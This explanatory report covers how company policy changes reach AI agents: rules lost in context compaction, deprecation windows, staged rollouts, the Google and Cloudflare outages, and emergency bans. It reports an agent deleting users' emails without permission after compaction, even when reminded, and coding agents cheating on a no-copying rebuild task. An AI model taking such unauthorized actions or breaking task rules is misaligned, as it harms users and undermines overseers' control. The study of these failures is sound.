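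Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied compaction in agents that had to rebuild a program without seeing its source code. Under the rules, the agents couldn't copy the original program or use the internet, and their own program had to be original. The prompt for the compaction summary included an instruction to keep any constraints that should persist.

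| Model | Rules missing from a summary, on average, out of 3 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 |

Each new summary drew on the previous one, so a lost rule stayed lost. Across the models, an average of 0.92 rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth. The scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 barely changed when the software compacted their history more often, so a company that measured only finished work wouldn't notice the loss. The agents that cheated had started cheating before their first summary, so the study doesn't show that missing rules caused it.

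Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions between people and coding agents, which contained 269 user instructions. The next summary kept 81% of them. It dropped 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. A purchasing policy consists mostly of instructions about how to work and what not to do, which are the types that summaries lose most often.

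A lost rule can lead to harm. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running on GPT-OSS-120B to suggest emails to delete, but to delete none until the user told it to. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in 100 sessions. After compaction and a neutral message to continue, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had lost the instruction. When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the number fell only to 13, so a model can break a rule even when the rule is in its context.

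In the wider tests, summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average. This average comes mostly from smaller open models and from conversations of about 100,000 tokens in which the instruction usually appeared once, near the beginning. GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the kind of conversation. Together with the 81% from real coding sessions, these results suggest that better systems already do better than the 17% average, although they still lose instructions too often to be relied on for an approval rule.

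When a policy changes partway through a task, the design of the compaction software matters as much as the model in determining whether the agent follows the new version. *RECAP* (2026) keeps the original task prompt word for word and replaces nearly everything after it with a summary, which protects a rule that never changes. But if version 7 of the policy is in the original prompt and version 8 arrived later, every compaction keeps version 7 exactly and keeps version 8 only if the summary mentions it. If one summary omits version 8, the agent would return to version 7 without anyone having decided that it should.

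Wang and colleagues propose keeping rules in a separate list. A small model reads each user message and adds any lasting instruction to the list, and the software attaches the list to every summary. This kept more than 90% of the instructions and raised compliance from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. However, as they describe it, the method only adds rules. After a policy change, the list could contain both "one approval" and "two approvals", which would bring back the original conflict.

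A company can handle its own policy more simply, because it already stores the official text outside the agent's history. After every compaction, its software can insert the current version and delete the old one, without relying on a model to retain either. The separate list would still be useful for instructions a user gives during the task that aren't recorded elsewhere.

### When to make a fresh plan

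An agent that receives version 8 of the policy can amend its plan or make a new one. For a new plan, the software starts a new history with the goal, the current policy, and the same record of payments, approvals and stored results that an agent needs at a safe point. The new history leaves out version 7 and the old plan.

No study described here compares these two options for a company policy and the strongest current models, so the choice depends on indirect evidence. The reversal tests support making a new proposal rather than repairing the old one, with the reservations already given. In the interruption tests, a correction did more damage the further the model had gone with its original reasoning. Making a new plan also takes little time compared with a two-week order.

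But the old history may contain useful reasoning. When Salle and colleagues removed the models' earlier reasoning before each summary, GPT-5.4's score on reproducing research papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6 was unaffected. Making a fresh plan after every small policy change would therefore sometimes do more harm than good.

The best choice therefore depends on how much of the old plan relied on the rule that changed.

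| Policy change | Better response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Payments above $25,000 need a second approval | Amend the plan | The change adds one request before step 11, and software can count the approvals |
| Order reports need a new format | Amend the plan | No earlier decision depended on the format |
| Suppliers must meet a new safety standard | Make a fresh plan | The choice of supplier, the price and the delivery date all relied on the old standard |
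| The budget for the order falls from $40,000 to $30,000 | Make a fresh plan | The agent may need to change the quantity, the supplier or the contract |

The StreamBench results fit this division, since when a change only added a requirement, agents that continued did about as well as those that rolled back. A fresh plan is also safer after several policy changes in one task, because the history then contains several outdated rules and perhaps a plan that mixes them. If the agent's first amended proposal fails a check, the software should have it write a new one from the current policy rather than edit the old one again.

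## How fast a new policy should spread and how long the old one may last

In the examples so far, version 8 took effect all at once, and version 7 stayed available for as long as any task needed it. A company with many agents has to decide how quickly to release version 8, which may contain a mistake, and how long to keep version 7 working for the tasks that still use it.

### What a deprecation notice promises

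Companies that run online services often have to withdraw old versions that customers still use. Customers' programs connect to a service through its API (application programming interface), a defined set of requests and replies, and can break when the API changes. Providers therefore announce a deprecation window, a period before the withdrawal when the old version still works.

Web services can include the notice in their replies as a header, a short labeled line sent with the content. *The Deprecation HTTP Response Header Field* (Dalal and Wilde, 2025) defines a header for the date from which the provider discourages use of part of a service. *The Sunset HTTP Header Field* (Wilde, 2019) defines one for the date when that part will probably stop responding. In one example, the first date is June 30, 2023, and the second is a year later.

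Neither header guarantees that a running task can finish. Deprecation doesn't change how the service behaves, but Dalal and Wilde warn developers not to assume that the behavior will stay the same after the deprecation date. The sunset date is only a hint, since the service might disappear earlier or later. Still, if a payment service's sunset date is June 30 and an order needs the service until July 10, the agent's software can read the date and find the conflict on the first day.

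Kubernetes, an open-source system for running programs across many machines, makes firmer promises. Kubernetes sets minimum periods according to how mature each API version is:

| API version | How long it keeps working |
|---|---|
| Stable | At least until the next major version of Kubernetes |
| Beta | At least 9 months or 3 releases after deprecation, whichever is longer |
| Alpha | No minimum |

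Kubernetes can also read data stored in an old format after it stops accepting requests in that format. Similarly, a company's software could refuse new payments under version 7 of the purchasing policy but still read an approval that a manager gave under that version.

Stripe, a payments company, has let customers keep old versions even longer. According to *Why Doesn't Stripe Automatically Upgrade API Versions?*, an undated post by someone who worked there, Stripe locks each account to the API version that is current when the account makes its first request. At the time of the post, Stripe didn't retire old versions. It also didn't upgrade customers automatically, because it could see which requests a program made but not which parts of the replies the program used. A company has the same difficulty when it tries to tell whether a policy change matters to a task. The drawback is that most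 customers have little reason to upgrade, so some keep using old versions indefinitely.

According to Stripe's *Versioning*, a request sent without a version number uses the account's default API version. If the company upgraded its account on day nine of the purchasing order, the deposit and the balance could go through under different versions. Stripe's *Upgrade your integration* therefore recommends naming the version in the code.

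AI developers give shorter notice and end service on a fixed date. Anthropic told developers on September 30, 2026, that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30 and recommended Claude Sonnet 5.5 instead, according to its *Model deprecations*. The company promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and requests to the model fail after the retirement date. OpenAI also lets customers use a deprecated model until its shutdown date. It gave users of its Agent Builder product a longer window of 180 days, from June 3 to November 30, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

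These windows are long compared with a two-week order, but they don't make an exception for work that has already begun. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, a notice from a company that sells automation software, warned customers that their existing automations would fail if they still used two older Claude models after that date. A company that pins tasks to a model therefore needs an earlier deadline of its own:

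last safe start = retirement date − longest run time

A 14-day order that uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 can safely start no later than November 16. If it started on November 20, the model would become unavailable four days before the order was due to finish, even though the company had two months' notice.

### How long the window should be

A company can set the window for its own policies by estimating how long its running tasks have left. Suppose 1,000 tasks are running under version 7 when version 8 arrives, and every new task starts on version 8. The remaining times average 5 days and follow an exponential distribution, which means that a task's chance of finishing in the next day doesn't depend on how long it has already run. The number still running after t days is:

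1,000 × e^(−t/5)

After 14 days, about 61 tasks remain, and after 30 days, 2 or 3. For 95% of all the tasks to finish, the company needs a window of 5 × ln 20, or about 15 days. For 99% to finish, it needs 23 days, so the next 4% of tasks add 8 days.

The average alone can be a poor guide to the slowest tasks. Suppose instead that 900 tasks average 3 days left and the other 100, which are waiting for people to reply, average 23. The overall average is still 5 days.

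| Days after the change | Tasks left if all average 5 days | Tasks left if 900 average 3 days and 100 average 23 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 368 | 250 |
| 14 | 61 | 63 |
| 30 | 2 or 3 | 27 |
| 60 | 0 | 7 |

The two groups look almost the same after two weeks, but after a month the second group has about ten times as many tasks left. So before the company announces a date, it should check how long its slowest past tasks took, including time spent waiting.

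The calculation also assumes that no new tasks start on version 7 once the window opens. If tasks could keep starting on version 7 throughout the window, about 1,000 would still be running when the window closed. A deprecation notice only discourages new use, so the company needs one date after which no task may start on version 7 and a later date after which no task may use it.

### What to do with the tasks that remain

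When a 14-day window closes, the company can start by checking which of the 61 remaining tasks the change affects. If it affects one in five, as in the earlier cost example, about 12 need a decision and the other 49 can continue under version 8, provided the new software can read their history.

| Condition of the task | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| The change doesn't affect its remaining steps | Move it to version 8 with a record of its finished work |
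| It can meet the new rule | Move it and request whatever is missing, such as a second approval |
| It can't meet the new rule but is nearly finished | Ask an authorized person for an extension that names the task and has an expiry date |
| It can't meet the new rule and has much left to do | Cancel it and compensate for its finished steps |

Without an expiry date, the extension would keep version 7 in use indefinitely. Wilde describes a similar limit for a single order, which a shop lists as pending and which disappears unless the customer confirms it in time.

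A two-week window does little to limit the harm from an unsafe policy, such as one that allows fraud. If all 1,000 tasks finished under version 7, they would run for a total of 5,000 task-days. Ending version 7 after 14 days would prevent only about 300 of those task-days, or 6%, because most tasks would already have finished. Ending it after one day would prevent 82%.

### Checking that nothing still uses the old version

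A company has to know that no task still depends on version 7 before deleting it. To help find remaining users, Anthropic lets customers export their usage by model and access key, and Kubernetes flags each request to a deprecated API and records which release will remove it. But these reports count requests, and a waiting agent doesn't make any, so an order that has waited six days for a supplier wouldn't appear in a report on the last five days.

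A stricter test comes from Zhang (2026), in *AiFlow*, which describes a system for updating services that process a language model's output. Each request takes a lease on the current version as it enters, and the system can retire version v only if:

Eligible(v) ≡ v ≠ Selected ∧ Lᵥ = 0 ∧ ¬Dirty(v) ∧ Bᵥ

The symbol ∧ means "and", so all four conditions must hold:

1. New requests no longer go to v.
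2. Lᵥ, the number of leases still held, is zero.
3. No request on v ended in a way that the system couldn't confirm. The symbol ¬ means "not", and Dirty(v) means that at least one did.
4. Bᵥ, a final check of the version's queues, connections and running calls, finds nothing left.

A request keeps its lease until all the work registered to it has finished, which may be after the caller has received an answer. In one test, a background audit was still using the old version after the request returned. The new version replaced the old one during the audit in three trials when tracking of registered work was switched off, but never when it was on.

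The test can't detect work that nobody registered. In six other trials, a step handed work to a background worker without waiting for it, and each time the system deleted the old version before the worker finished. For the purchasing order, the company would have to register delegated subtasks, unanswered approval requests and payments scheduled at the bank.

Zhang also compared two ways to bring in the next version. Strict publication stops accepting requests until the old ones have finished. Deferred publication sends new requests to the new version while the old ones finish, but it keeps at most two versions and refuses further updates until one retires. The table shows the share of all requests that the system answered within half a second on the latest version due by then, when an update was due every 400 milliseconds.

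| Requests per second | Strict publication | Deferred publication |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25.2% | 35.2% |
| 80 | 22.5% | 8.5% |

At the lower rate, strict publication rejected about two-thirds of requests while it waited. At the higher rate, deferred publication often refused updates because two versions were still in use, so more requests ran on an outdated version.

These tests covered two simple workflows in a single program, with updates far more frequent than any company's policy changes. The choice looks different when tasks last two weeks, because strict publication would then stop the company from starting any new orders for up to 14 days. Deferred publication would avoid this, but it could run into the limit of two versions, since at the rate assumed earlier there is a 61% chance of another policy change within those 14 days. Version 9 would then have to wait for the last version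 7 order to finish, or the company would have to keep three versions.

### Two policy changes that spread too fast

A new policy may be worse than the one it replaces. In a staged rollout, a company applies a change to a small share of tasks first and widens it if nothing goes wrong. Temporal, for example, lets a customer send a chosen percentage of work to a new version, and its sample setting is 5%. Two large outages in 2025 began with changes that skipped this small first stage.

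The first was at Google Cloud on June 12, 2025. According to Google's incident report, engineers had added a new check in May to Service Control, the system that decides whether a request is authorized and within its limits. They released the code region by region, but the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy was present, so the gradual release never tested it. On June 12, Google added a policy with unintended blank fields. Its database copied the policy around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed in region after region as it read the blank fields.

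Engineers found the cause within about 10 minutes and finished switching off the faulty check within about 40. One large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover, because the restarting servers overloaded the database they all depended on. If Google had sent the policy to one region first, the crash would probably have shown up there within minutes. Google promised to spread such data gradually in future, even when a setting has to apply worldwide.

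Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, had its outage on November 18, 2025. According to Cloudflare, engineers changed the access permissions on a database, and a routine query began to return duplicate entries. The query built a file that Cloudflare's software uses to recognize bots, and the duplicates roughly doubled the file's size. The file then had more entries than the software could handle, and the software crashed. Cloudflare produced a new file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network, because attackers change their methods quickly. Serious failures began at about 11:20 UTC, traffic was mostly back to normal by 14:30, and all systems had recovered by 17:06.

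In both cases, the company released one part of the change gradually and another part everywhere at once. Google released the code gradually but not the policy. Cloudflare was updating its database gradually, but every file went to the entire network. A company could make the same mistake by releasing new payment software gradually in May and then switching every copy to version 8 in June. If the software had applied only version 7 until then, the code that counts two approvals would never have run on a real order.

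Cloudflare's case also shows why one successful trial may not be enough. While the database update was incomplete, each new file could be good or bad depending on which part of the database produced it. The network failed, recovered and failed again, so engineers at first suspected an attack. A staged rollout would have limited the damage only if it had tested every new file, because a single trial could have happened to use a good one.

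A trial that checks only for crashes can also miss errors. Some Cloudflare customers were on older software that kept running but gave all traffic the lowest possible score, which marked every visitor as a likely bot. Sites that blocked bots therefore turned away real people. A faulty purchasing policy could similarly fail without crashing anything, by sending every request for a second approval to a manager who has left the company.

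### Testing both versions before release

Some mistakes in a policy are easy to find before it applies to any real task. Microsoft's *Policy Versioning*, a tutorial on policies for agents, compares two versions of a five-rule policy. In its example, a legal team wants the software to block outgoing email completely instead of asking a person to approve it, but whoever makes the change accidentally edits the rule for money transfers too.

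Comparing the two files shows every edit but not which edits change what the software does, so the tutorial runs the same five requests through both versions.

| Request | Version 1 | Version 2 | Planned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search documents | Allow | Allow | No change |
| Write a file | Block | Block | No change |
| Send an email | Ask a person | Block | Yes |
| Delete a database | Block | Block | No change |
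| Transfer funds | Ask a person | Block | No |

The team had listed the email rule as the only expected change, so the transfer rule is an error to fix before release. Version 2 also raises the priority of the rule against writing files, which matters only when the company combines this policy with another. The test can't detect that effect because it covers version 2 alone, so the company should test version 2 together with the other policies that apply to the agent.

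The purchasing company could test version 8 on last month's orders. Its software would apply versions 7 and 8 to every recorded payment and list the decisions that differ. The list would show how many orders need a second approval and whether version 8 blocks anything by accident.

The software can also compare the versions on live work. When a Stripe customer upgrades, Stripe's upgrade guide describes how to do this for the messages that Stripe sends about events such as payments:

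1. The customer sets up a second address for messages in the new format and programs its software to ignore them.
2. The customer turns on the new address, and Stripe sends every message twice, once in each format.
3. The customer switches its software to act on the new messages. The software answers the old ones with an error, so Stripe will send them again if the customer has to switch back.
4. Once the new format works correctly, the customer turns off the old address.

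Similarly, payment software could check every payment against both policies but enforce only version 7, and record each case in which version 8 would have decided differently. This is safe because version 8 can't block anything yet, but it also can't show what an agent would do after a refusal. If version 8 would have blocked a payment at step 6, the steps recorded after it belong to an order that wouldn't have happened. Testing the agent's response requires a trial that enforces version 8.

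### Why a trial on new tasks can mislead

A staged rollout usually starts with new tasks, which avoids mixing policies within a task. But new tasks take the longest to reach their late steps. Suppose the company starts 20 orders a day and puts one of them on version 8, and each order's balance is paid 12 days after the order starts. No balance will be paid under version 8 until 12 days into the rollout.

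| Day of the trial | Orders started on version 8 | Orders that have reached the final payment |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 14 | 14 | 2 |
| 42 | 42 | 30 |

The company might move every new order to version 8 after a week without problems, before any order has reached the payment that version 8 was written to control. By the day the first order reached that payment, 127 orders would have started on version 8.

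Even the 30 payments on day 42 are limited evidence. A fault that affects one order in ten has a 4% chance of missing all 30 (0.9³⁰), and a fault that affects one in a hundred has a 74% chance. The company should therefore widen the trial according to how many orders have passed each important step, not how many days have gone by. It can get evidence sooner by running test orders that begin at step 10 with an invented history. It could also move a few real orders to version 8 just before their final payment, which would also test the change on orders with a version 7 history.

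The company also needs to be able to return to version 7 until this evidence arrives. Stripe lets customers return to their previous API version for 72 hours after an upgrade. That is long enough for a program that makes the same requests every hour, but a fault in the final payment of an order would first appear nine days after the 72 hours ended. The company shouldn't delete version 7 until version 8 has handled a reasonable number of orders from start to finish, even if all the version 7 tasks finish sooner.

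A staged rollout also makes it more likely that one agent hands work to another on a different version, which caused the misread supplier rating described earlier. If each agent gets its version separately, the share of orders with mixed versions grows quickly:

| Share of agents on version 8 | Mixed orders with two agents | Mixed orders with three agents |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 14% |
| 25% | 38% | 56% |
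| 50% | 50% | 75% |

When two agents handle an order, the chance that they use different versions is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of agents on version 8. A trial at 5% would include few of these mixed orders, so problems caused by mixing versions might not become obvious until the rollout was half complete. These errors would be hard to trace, because each agent could be working correctly under its own version.

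If every agent follows a version number attached to the order, like the label on a network packet, no order is handled under a mix of old and new rules, but retiring the old version takes longer. The company can't delete version 7 of the supplier-checking agent while any purchasing agent on version 7 might still need it, even if no agent has called it for a week.

### Emergency prohibitions

A staged rollout protects the company from a faulty new rule, but it also prolongs the harm that the rule is meant to stop.

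Suppose a ban on a criminal's bank account reaches 5% of payments on the first day, 25% on the second, 50% on the third, and all of them on the fourth. The payments that escape the ban add up to 0.95 + 0.75 + 0.50 = 2.2 days' worth. If the fraud costs $10,000 a day, the staged rollout allows $22,000 of losses. Now suppose the ban has a 2% chance of containing a fault that would cost $100,000 if it reached every payment at once. Immediate release then has an expected loss of $2,000, so it is much cheaper. With these invented figures, the staged rollout makes sense only if the old policy costs less than about $900 a day.

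As a middle option, the company can try the ban on one payment server for 10 minutes and then release it everywhere.

| Release | Loss from delay | Expected loss from a faulty ban | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over three days | $22,000 | Close to $0 | About $22,000 |
| Everywhere at once | $0 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| After a 10-minute trial that catches 80% of faults | Up to $70 | $400 | Up to $470 |

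Ten minutes would probably have been enough to reveal a crash like Google's, which happened as soon as the software read the bad policy. It wouldn't reveal a fault that appears only in rare cases. If a large payment to the fraudulent account is due during that time, somebody should stop it by hand.

An emergency ban is also safer if the software can already apply it. Adding an account number to an existing blocklist is less risky than installing a new program, but Google's and Cloudflare's outages both involved data that existing software couldn't handle. The company can prepare by regularly blocking and unblocking a test account, so the first real ban doesn't rely on code that has never run. If a new blocklist is unreadable, the software should keep using the last good one and alert a person. After its outage, Google planned to let requests through when a check fails. That suits a usage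 limit, but payment software that did the same would send money without approval.

Finally, the company needs to know when the ban is in force. *Beyond Centralized Policy Decision Points* (Nazir, Rehmani and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several servers evaluate each request for protected data, such as medical records, and a majority must approve it before anyone can see the data. A new policy becomes active once the required majority of servers has applied it, and servers on another version can't contribute to a decision.

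A majority is enough in that system because no server can release data alone. But if a company has five payment servers that can each send money independently, and only four have the ban, the fifth can still pay the criminal. The company should wait for all five to confirm the new rule and disconnect any server that doesn't respond within a few minutes.

An emergency rule can be crude, because a better one can follow. On the day it discovers a fraud, the company could hold every payment above $25,000 that has only one approval. The rest of version 8 could then roll out in stages as usual while the money stays in the company's account.
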